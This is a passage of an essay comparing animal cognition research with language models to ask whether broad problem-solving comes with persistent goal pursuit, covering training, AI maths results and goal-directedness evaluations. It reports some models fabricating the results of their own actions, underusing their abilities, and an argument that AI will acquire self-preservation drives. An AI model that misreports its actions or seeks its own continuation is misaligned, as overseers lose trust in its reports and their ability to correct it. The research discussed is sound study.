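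Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton (2022), in *Waiting for a better possibility*, made a similar comparison in ten Eurasian jays. The birds could wait for a better food, though some waited much longer than others. They also took five tests of spatial memory, spatial relationships and learning, and those that did better tended to wait longer. Cuttlefish that waited longer for a shrimp also learned colours faster, so longer waiting goes with better test scores in three distant lineages.

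This is the best comparative evidence for the coupling claim, because it concerns differences between individuals and not just the presence of both abilities in a species. But the samples differ greatly in size, and the chimpanzee result deserves the most weight. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, a correlation must exceed about 0.31 in a sample of 40, 0.63 in a sample of 10 and 0.81 in a sample of 6. A study of six cuttlefish can detect only an extremely strong link, and if it reports one, the true link is probably weaker.

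A correlation also doesn't show what causes it. Persistence may help an animal solve problems, or persistence and problem-solving may both depend on something else, such as good health, calmness around people or working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while the animal uses it. An animal needs working memory both to combine two steps of a problem and to keep a goal in mind when distracted.

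Crows have considerable working memory. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, trained two carrion crows for about ten months to look at an array of coloured squares, remember it through a short delay and peck the one square that had changed colour. The crows were right about 95 per cent of the time with two squares, 82 per cent with three, about 76 per cent with four and about 56 per cent with five. Their performance suggests a capacity of about four items, similar to that of monkeys in nearly the same task. Other methods have given estimates as low as two for monkeys, so only the direct comparison means much. Balakhonov and Rose suggest that if crows and primates evolved this capacity separately, it may be a general requirement for advanced cognition. If they are right, working memory could explain why patient animals score well on tests, even if problem-solving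 doesn't depend on patience itself.

Parrots tolerate long delays for better food, as apes and crows do, but they may be poor at holding back a reach. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* raises the possibility that the cylinder task instead measures this ability poorly. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, outperformed two macaw species with more specialised diets. This goes against the proposal that animals with specialised diets should be more patient because they have to work or wait for their food. If waiting and holding back a reach are separate abilities, a single score for "self-control" cannot represent an animal's persistence.

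### Is there a general ability to compare?

So far "breadth of problem-solving" has meant roughly how many kinds of problem a species can solve. Supporters of the coupling claim usually have in mind a single underlying ability instead. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. In 2017 Judith Burkart and colleagues argued that some other animals have such a factor too, which set off a dispute.

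*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of *g* in monkeys and apes, mice, dogs and some birds, and says that it typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in performance. That sounds substantial, but it takes only modest correlations to produce it. If an animal takes k tests and every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the share of variation that the first factor accounts for is

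(1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

With six tests, a share of 40 per cent requires a correlation of only 0.28. If the tests were uncorrelated, the share would still be 17 per cent, and in a sample of 20 animals chance correlations would raise it to roughly 30 per cent.

Many studies are no larger than that. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* notes that such studies typically have fewer than 20 animals, and cites three studies with 15 correlations each, of which 6, 8 and 12 were below 0.25. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animal tests and found an average of about 0.19, which they considered weak support for general intelligence.

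Weak correlations could also come from unreliable tests. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that researchers seldom know whether an animal would score similarly if tested again. If only half of the variation in scores on each test reflects lasting differences in ability and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.19. Poirier's average is therefore compatible with a stronger general factor than it suggests, but the possibility of noise is not evidence that such a factor exists.

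Even studies of the same species treat general intelligence differently. The study of waiting in chimpanzees assumes that a set of tests can measure general intelligence. But *A Modular Mind?* describes earlier work by Herrmann and colleagues in which a single factor could not account for chimpanzees' performance on 15 kinds of physical and social task.

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, reject the idea of a single ability on evolutionary grounds. They argue that tool use, cooperation and taking another's perspective evolve separately, each under its own pressures, and that researchers expect them to cluster because they do in humans. Their main example is that domesticated animals can follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, while apes mostly don't unless they have spent a lot of time with people. A test that relied on pointing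 would rank a dog above a chimpanzee, but the ranking would be little evidence of either animal's general problem-solving ability.

According to *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, *g* describes a population, not how general any one agent is. A species that could solve only two kinds of puzzle would have a strong *g*, despite its very narrow abilities, if the individuals that were good at one kind were always good at the other. If all members of a species could solve everything equally well, there would be no differences to explain and so no *g*. A strong *g* in mice therefore wouldn't show that mice are general problem-solvers, and a weak one in ravens wouldn't count against the breadth that ravens have shown.

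A general factor might reflect motivation, since hungrier or bolder animals would tend to do better on every test that offers food. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* treats the common factor in dogs as only a statistical construct until it has been checked against something else, and uses exploration and attraction to novelty as the check. The study suggests that dogs that explore more may learn more over a lifetime and so become more able, as the coupling claim predicts, or that they may just be more willing to engage with the tests.

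### Monkeys that refused the lettuce

Lineages also differ in how animals respond when a reward is worse than before. In 1928 Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys find lettuce where they had learned to expect banana. They normally ate lettuce, but this time they searched for the missing banana, rejected the lettuce and became aggressive towards the experimenter. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast. In the standard version, rats that have been drinking a strong sugar solution are switched to a weak one, and for a while they drink less of it than rats that have only ever had the weak one.

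The kind of learned values in Lind's simulated ravens would not produce this effect. Suppose a food worth 6 becomes worth 2, and the animal moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the new value each time it eats. The estimate falls to 5.2, then 4.56, and keeps approaching 2 without dropping below it. An animal that responded only to this estimate would slow down until it matched animals that had always had the poorer food. Rats slow down more than that, so they must be comparing the food with something they remember or expect.

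Papini (2022), in *Mechanisms Underlying Absolute and Relative Reward Value in Vertebrates*, reports that experiments find this contrast in mammals but not in goldfish, toads or turtles. Goldfish and toads adjust gradually, much as the calculation predicts. The results for birds are mixed. Starlings showed contrast when the quality of their food fell, while pigeons did not when the amount fell.

One proposed function of this frustration is to break an animal's attachment to a place that no longer provides rewards and make it search elsewhere. Early mammals used a lot of energy, so they needed to adjust quickly. If this is correct, frustration helps with one part of flexible goal pursuit, changing the means when they fail, while reducing persistence with the old means.

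However, the pattern fits ancestry better than intelligence. Opossums and mice show contrast, though they are not considered as intelligent as ravens. The failures in fish, toads and turtles may also depend on the method. In one experiment, the same rats drank less than expected after the change but slowed their running towards the sugar only gradually. If the experimenters had recorded only the running, the rats' results would have resembled those of goldfish.

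### A survey of hot messes

In 2023 a machine learning researcher compared minds in a different way, by asking people for their impressions. The researcher wanted to test the common view that AI will pursue one goal more single-mindedly as it becomes very intelligent. Fourteen colleagues took part, all of whom had doctorates or were working towards them. Four of them listed a total of 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, human institutions and AI models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single, self-consistent set of goals explains what the entity does. No one ranked both, so no one could fit one ranking to the other.

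Entities ranked higher on average for intelligence tended to be ranked lower for coherence. This held separately for living creatures, institutions and AI models. If these subjective rankings are accurate, they count against a strong form of the coupling claim, that more intelligence always goes with more consistent goal pursuit.

There are good reasons not to rely on the survey results. The group surveyed was small, and its members had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood the question about coherence differently. The survey also measured opinions about crows and ants, and it is unclear whether anyone can judge how coherent an ant is.

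Critics also objected that raters may have confused coherence with simplicity. A thermostat is easy to describe as pursuing one goal because it does only one thing. One critic imagined a tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree would never pull the lever, however dry it was, yet it seems coherent because a simple model describes it well. A rat that presses a lever for food one day, explores the next and looks for a mate the day after seems less consistent, although it is far better than the tree at pursuing each of these goals. A low coherence ranking may therefore reflect having many goals and many ways to pursue them, which is compatible with flexible goal pursuit.

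The researcher also found that raters judged the living creatures to be more coherent than AI models they considered equally intelligent. The researcher suggested that evolution may preserve extra intelligence only when an animal uses it to survive and breed. On this explanation, the coherence comes from natural selection, and intelligence alone need not produce it. The evidence is very thin, since the raters may just not have known how to compare such different things, but the reasoning is the same as that behind the separation claim.

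### Whether one scale can hold an ape and an octopus

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a more systematic account of how goal pursuit and intelligence might be connected. He describes a series of steps on the line leading to humans. Early vertebrates, which he models on modern lizards, could act towards a goal and stop when they reached it. Early mammals added an executive level, which let them consider several options, hold back an action and plan before acting. Early great apes could also reflect on their own decisions and understand causes, and humans came to form goals together and hold one another to them.

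In this theory, each major advance in intelligence is an advance in how an animal controls its pursuit of goals, so the two abilities grow together. The reward experiments fit the theory to some extent, since mammals react to a disappointing reward in a way that turtles do not. Crows fit it less well, because they matched great apes on the cylinder task and did well with tools but are not on the line that leads to humans, so they must have reached similar levels by another route. That would be impressive convergence if researchers could establish it. But because the theory already describes cognitive progress as better control of goal-directed action, it shows how the coupling claim could be true more than it provides independent evidence for it.

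Barton and Barrett doubt that such levels exist. They trace the idea of executive control to Western worries about moral order, and argue that psychologists carried it over from humans to other animals without asking whether it fit those animals. They also question why crows are called "feathered apes" when no one calls apes wingless crows. In their view, sensing and moving are part of thinking, and an animal's body shapes what it can know and how.

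Two of their examples are hard to dismiss. Psychologists have long used the A-not-B task to test whether babies understand that a hidden object still exists. A baby that fails can pass if the experimenter attaches weights to its arms at the right moment or stands it up. If the task measured only that understanding, these physical changes should not matter. In the second example, three species of primate watched sleight-of-hand tricks. How well the animals predicted the outcome depended on how far their own thumbs could move against their fingers, so controlling for differences in their hands would have removed the explanation.

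The argument weakens any ranking of an octopus against an ape. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms and almost unlimited ways of moving them, so the same task may be very different for the two animals. The argument is also another reason to doubt the comparison of 36 species, since animals reach around a tube differently with a hoof, a beak or a hand.

This objection applies less to experiments that compare an animal with itself. In the devaluation test, a rat has a lever and a chain, and only the value of one food changes. Its paws and eyes stay the same, so they cannot explain why it drops one action and keeps the other. Barton and Barrett see value in comparing close relatives. They accept that distant lineages have converged in behaviour, but doubt that the same processes produce it. By this reasoning, the link between waiting and test scores among 40 chimpanzees is more informative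 than ravens and chimpanzees both scoring 100 per cent.

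## Language models: problem-solving trained before goal pursuit

No animal species solves a broad range of problems without having goals, but engineers may have come closer to building a system that does. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can now write software, analyse data and prove new theorems. They are the first broad problem-solvers that did not evolve by natural selection.

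Language models also learn in an order that no animal follows. They learn from text first and get rewards for results only later, whereas a young animal needs food from the start. If most of a model's ability comes from the text, that favours the separation claim, but ability that stays weak until the rewards begin would favour the coupling claim.

### What each stage of training rewards

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in an enormous collection of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

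People have already written the text, so the model's predictions can't change it. This stage therefore never rewards the model for bringing something about, which means it doesn't directly reward goal pursuit of any kind. It does reward knowledge of goals, because much of the text is by or about people who have them. To predict the next move in a chess game, for example, it helps to work out what the player is trying to do. The model is a little like Tolman's late-fed rats before day 11, which knew the maze but had found no food in it. The model is a clearer example of learning before goal pursuit, though, because the rats were hungry all along.

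Models gain some breadth at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 and trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do short sums if the prompt contained a few examples. But models of that period were poor at problems with several steps. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer recall in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier every AI system had struggled with simple primary-school word problems.

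*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at this point as a dynamical system rather than an optimiser. Its text leads to more text, as one day's weather leads to the next, without being directed towards any particular result. Developers have to add that direction through further training.

They do this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. In a simple version, the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the answers. Suppose two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each solution is weighted by the difference between its score and the average, so training makes the steps in the right solutions more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Because the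 program checks only the answer, any way of working that raises the success rate becomes more common, including checking results, dropping a failed approach and starting again. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models learn this kind of backtracking during reinforcement learning.

This stage therefore directly rewards goal-oriented behaviour and indirectly rewards switching to a different means. It doesn't guarantee flexible goal pursuit, because reward can also produce habits, as it did in the overtrained mice. A model might write "let me check that" because the phrase has often come before a reward, whether or not the current problem calls for checking.

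Reinforcement learning has also made models work for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* describes a 2025 model that OpenAI tested on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company said it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than methods made for mathematics. One of its researchers said that the earlier model o1 thought for seconds and the new one for hours.

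Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and letting it take one action after another. They often also train it on such tasks with reinforcement learning. Small mistakes add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake 61 per cent of the time, but 200 steps only 13 per cent of the time. If it corrects half of its mistakes, its chance of completing 200 steps with none left uncorrected rises to 37 per cent. Training on long tasks therefore rewards persistent goal pursuit, at least until the task is over.

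However, the user sets the goal, and the agent can stop when the task is done. Training on such tasks need not reward any goal that lasts beyond the task, so it could produce what Drexler calls responsive agency.

### Theorems from a single prompt

The best evidence that models can solve new problems comes from mathematics, because the training text can't contain a solution to a problem that nobody has solved. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not made public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

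Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems came from most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which they estimate very roughly cost between $100 and $1,000. They note that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier work. In August, OpenAI had estimated that solving ten other open problems would cost about $2,000 in total, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

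Mathematicians often care about a problem for years before they solve it, but the model had no history with any of these problems. It received a question it hadn't chosen, worked on it for a few hours and stopped. This is hard to explain under a version of the coupling claim that requires standing goals, such as a lasting interest in number theory.

A model given a single prompt could still try and abandon a great many approaches. By the same estimate, three hours of computing is roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, and even a million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. OpenAI released the prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how often the model changed its approach on the others. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI did not even reveal whether the proofs came from a single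 attempt or repeated attempts.

One of the papers, on a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, shows why this matters. This version asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need the formula. If the model first looked for the formula, failed, and then found a proof without it, this would be a good example of changing the means to reach a fixed end. It would not be one if the model never looked for the formula, because it would have had no failure to respond to.

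In the most famous result in the release, the model proved that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that the proof stunned leading mathematicians. OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that another system, from the startup Physical Superintelligence, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run.

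OpenAI has also trained models to persist. Its *First Proof submissions* describes an earlier model's work on First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics. The researcher James R. Lee said that OpenAI was training the model to be more rigorous, with the aim that it could "think continuously for many hours". The model solved two of the problems when the researchers first tried it and, by their estimate, at least three more as training continued. The coupling claim predicts this kind of improvement during training meant to sustain effort. But the training was also meant to make the model more rigorous, and either change could explain the extra solutions.

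The researchers also sometimes suggested that the model retry, so people supplied part of the persistence in those cases. A hyena has to keep working at the box on its own, but a person or a few lines of ordinary code can restart a model each time it stops. A system may therefore be able to solve a problem that takes many attempts without being inclined to keep trying.

### First attempts at ordinary research work

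Results in mathematics may make these models look more general than they are. Marcus suggests that OpenAI's system could be a clever use of proof-checking software and computer-generated training data that does not generalize beyond subjects where a computer can check the answer. The olympiad model's general-purpose training is some evidence against this, but the best test is to give models other kinds of work.

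The research group Epoch AI tested language models on tasks from its own office, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

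Supporters of the coupling claim would expect this result. A model that settles for its first attempt isn't pursuing a goal very persistently, and the models did worse on these open-ended tasks than Epoch expects of its staff.

Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests a different reason for stopping early. Someone who can't see that a first draft is bad has no reason to write a second, however much they care about the result. If the models have the same problem, they lack judgement more than persistence. Training may explain this, because a program can check a proof or a piece of software, but nobody has an equally easy way to check a research plan.

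Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the office tasks. Either the index doesn't measure some of the skills the tasks require, or one model uses similar skills better.

### When mistakes differ from one attempt to the next

If a model were pursuing a goal of its own, its mistakes might all lean the same way. Hägele and colleagues looked for such a pattern by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing the error into two parts:

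error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

An answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The squared differences between an answer and the right one add up to 0 if the answer is right and 2 if it is wrong. A model that picks the right option 40 per cent of the time, and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time, has an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), with the right option listed first, so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The other 0.72 is variance, which makes up 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6 of the error.

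| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong option 20% | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last row shows that a much better model can have higher error-incoherence. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same option, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of answers it gets right.

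The main results use a logarithmic version of this calculation, and squared error gives similar results. Hägele and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge and to questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. They also tested agents that had to repair faults in real software, recording which automatic checks each repair passed. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

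Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher on every kind of task when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, and the longer-than-usual attempts still had clearly higher error-incoherence. These attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones, which suggests that the models' ability did not depend on their errors being consistent.

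Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

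If this also happens in larger systems, knowing a goal and sticking to it are partly separate abilities, even in a model trained specifically to pursue a goal. But the imitation task is very simple, and nobody has shown that a model's behavior on it predicts how the model behaves when it spends a day writing software.

Averaging a model's answers also changes its error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers per science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the worked example above, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04. The model itself would not change, so error-incoherence depends partly on how people use a model, not only on what it has learned.

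### Do inconsistent mistakes show that there is no goal?

A chess beginner who badly wants to win may lose ten games in ten different ways. The losses vary because the beginner lacks skill, but the goal is the same in every game. Likewise, a model that makes inconsistent errors may still have a goal.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes several objections of this kind. It describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is variance, so its error-incoherence is very high, but it almost never makes a mistake and could pursue a goal very successfully. By contrast, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly consistent, although it pursues no goal.

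The critique also distinguishes lack of ability from propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. The small models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the optimiser's path, which doesn't show that they were pursuing a different goal. A consistent error is therefore poor evidence that a model has the wrong goal, just as an inconsistent error is poor evidence that it has no goal.

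In a reply, one of the researchers agreed with part of this and suggested a more exact name, "cross-sample error-consistency". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They also accept that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals.

A narrower result still holds. When these models failed at long tasks, they mostly failed in different ways on different attempts, so a single wrong goal that persisted across attempts probably doesn't explain most of the failures. The result does not cover successful attempts, which matter most for the coupling claim.

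Both sides treat reliable goal pursuit as something that training has to add. Hägele and colleagues argue that almost no dynamical system acts as an optimiser, so developers should not expect a model to become one without a lot of work. The critique replies that almost no dynamical system produces grammatical English either, yet training produced language models. It adds that AI companies are already doing the work, because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. The shared assumption fits the separation claim better than the idea that goal pursuit comes automatically with knowledge.

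A commenter on the critique defends something close to the coupling claim. The commenter imagines a system that has every skill except the ability to break new problems down into ones it can already solve. It could be better than most people at most tasks, but it couldn't solve anything new. The commenter argues that a system has to stay on course throughout a long chain of steps to solve a new problem that way.

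This is a good reason to expect goal pursuit within a task, but it doesn't imply that the system must have goals before or after the task. The OpenAI model may well have kept working on one problem for three hours, but that would not give it a reason to prefer one theorem to another the next day.

### Measuring whether a model uses the ability it has

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes measuring goal pursuit more directly, by checking whether a system's behaviour would be nearly the best possible for many simple goals, each of which rewards only a few outcomes. Xu and Rivera tested this measure in small artificial environments. As with the animals' puzzle boxes, a poor result could reflect a lack of ability or effort.

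Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures heights well enough that its towers could average 17 centimetres, but they average only 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 by making full use of what skill it has.

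The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is off by about 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres for one measurement and 0.2 for the average of 16. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block, to find out how well it could measure. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead after measuring each block once. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10.

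Other tasks tested planning and building, some with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Most of the eight models, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

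The models ranked much the same for goal-directedness from task to task. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a persistence test, in which a model stacked blocks until the tower fell and could then give up or start again. Goal-directedness was not strongly related to ability. This gives some support to the separation claim, because it suggests that a model can have more of one without more of the other. But eight models is a very small sample, and none combined wide ability with a complete lack of goal-directedness.

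The experiment also supports a practical version of the coupling claim, because models that did not fully use their abilities built worse towers than they could have. It is uncertain whether this still holds. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and left out the reasoning models available then, which kept making up the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has since become much more important. Training may also have given the models competing aims, such as keeping answers short, which would reduce their effort on the blocks, just as the need to save energy reduces an animal's effort on a puzzle.

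One part of the study resembles a devaluation test. Everitt and colleagues either encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or told it that its answer didn't matter, so why bother. The model did better when encouraged, though still not as well as it could have, and worse when discouraged. It might be adjusting its effort to the value of the result, or it might be predicting text, since people who write that something doesn't matter often follow it with careless work. A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would let a model discover what two actions produce, make one product useless without mentioning either action, and then see which action the model chose.

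*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour and examines the model's internals. The agent coped well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making its task harder. It also coped with instrumental goals, which it had to achieve to reach its main goal. But goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task influenced its behaviour.

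The team then used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activity. They tested whether the activity contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. No comparable experiment exists for the wasps or the cuttlefish, whose expectations researchers have to infer from behaviour. A successful probe would show only that the information is there. To show that the agent uses that information to choose its actions, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the choices change.

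## How far evidence from evolved minds carries over to trained AI

Language models learn very differently from animals, so findings about animals apply to them only if some of the same pressures act on both. Researchers disagree about whether any do.

### Why the same pressures might act on AI

Sharks and dolphins have much the same body shape, although dolphins descend from land mammals. Both evolved streamlined bodies because these save energy when chasing prey through the open sea. In 2023 two AI safety researchers suggested looking at minds in the same way. If separate lineages keep evolving intelligence and agency, there may be a deep pressure towards them, and it may act on AI as well.

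Convergence always depends on circumstances. A jellyfish lives in the same sea as a shark but has a completely different shape. To predict anything about AI from convergence in animals, we need to know what conditions that convergence depended on and whether AI meets them, which is often hard to work out.

Brains and artificial networks have already converged in some ways. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) describes networks trained to recognise objects, in which the activity of some units matched that of neurons in the visual system of people doing the same task. A possible reason is that edges are the simplest and most conspicuous features of natural images, so any system that learns to see benefits from detecting them early on.

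Engineers borrowed the layered design of such networks from the brain, so this case isn't fully independent. Computer chips may be a cleaner one. If we mark off a part of a brain or a large chip that contains N elements, the number of connections C between that part and the rest follows a rule of the same form in both:

C = k · N^p

Here k is the average number of connections per element, and p lies between 0 and 1. If p were 0.75, a part 16 times as large would have only 8 times as many outside connections. Brains and chips both have to fit a lot of wiring into a small space.

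In these examples we can name the problem that the two systems share. This is harder for goal pursuit, because animals pursue goals at least partly to get food, which a language model doesn't need.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) generalizes from animals to AI with much more confidence. Minai models all general intelligence on animal intelligence, defining general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment "on its own behalf". Minai argues that such an agent needs drives, including curiosity and self-preservation, and expects AI to acquire them as it becomes more general.

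This definition assumes the coupling claim, so it can't support it. But Minai also gives an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. Nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong in a complex task, so a robot waiter has to work out its own intermediate goals as it goes, such as finding another way to a table when its path is blocked. Otherwise it will constantly need instructions. This is a good reason to expect flexible goal pursuit during the task, but a poor reason to expect self-preservation, because another robot can take over if the first one breaks down.

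We also can't learn much directly from animals about the level of ability that matters most for AI. Solé and Seoane discuss attributes of the human brain that separate us from every other living species. Human-level generality has evolved only once, so we have no independent cases to compare. Our ancestors also pursued goals long before they were human, so finding both goal pursuit and general intelligence in us is no evidence that one requires the other. Anyone who uses ravens and octopuses as evidence about human-level AI has to assume that a trend among animals continues beyond them.

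### What natural selection and training reward

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) argues that AI does not meet the conditions that gave animals their goals. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, however good its memory is, so every mental ability evolved to serve survival and breeding.

Training acts on a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In the simplest version, each training step changes a parameter w as follows:

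new w = w − η · dL/dw

L is the penalty for errors on the training tasks, dL/dw is how fast the penalty grows as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. If raising w would increase the penalty, training lowers w. In text prediction, L depends only on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the model will still exist tomorrow.

The table sets out the main contrasts that Drexler draws.

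| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Whole organisms that survive and breed | Parameters, designs and training methods that give good results on tasks |
| What a failure contributes | Nothing, beyond removing its genes | Information about how to adjust the parameters |
| How a useful design spreads | To descendants | To any developer, through publications and shared code |
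| Whether the system has to maintain itself | Yes | No, because people can copy it, update it and run it when they need it |

Drexler concludes that training produces responsive agency by default. He argues that a drive to survive doesn't organise everything else in an AI system, as it does in an animal, and that developers can build very capable systems without one. AI could still pursue goals, or even try to preserve itself.

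Instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, is a well-known argument for the opposite view. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Drexler accepts this for agents that act on final goals. But the argument assumes the agent already has a goal, so it can't show that an intelligent system must have one. The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked.

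### Where goals come from

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces goals back to the need of living things to maintain themselves. A cell dies if it stops making the molecules it consists of, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Animals also evolved internal substitutes for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. A language model has nothing comparable to maintain. If the power fails, the model stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that language models have no goals of their own and take their goals from their users.

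Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the same property of living things but reaches a stronger conclusion. Jaeger argues that organisms can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas people always supply an algorithm's goals, either directly or through the training data. Jaeger counts setting one's own goals among seven minimal features of general intelligence, and so concludes that current kinds of algorithms cannot achieve it.

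Drexler, Heylighen and Jaeger agree that current AI has no built-in drive to survive, but they disagree about what this means for its intelligence. Minai disagrees with all three about where AI is heading.

| | Does general intelligence require goals of one's own? | Will AI have such goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Minai | Yes, by definition | Yes, as it becomes general |
| Jaeger | Yes, by definition | Not with present kinds of algorithm |
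| Drexler | No | Only if training or design puts them there |
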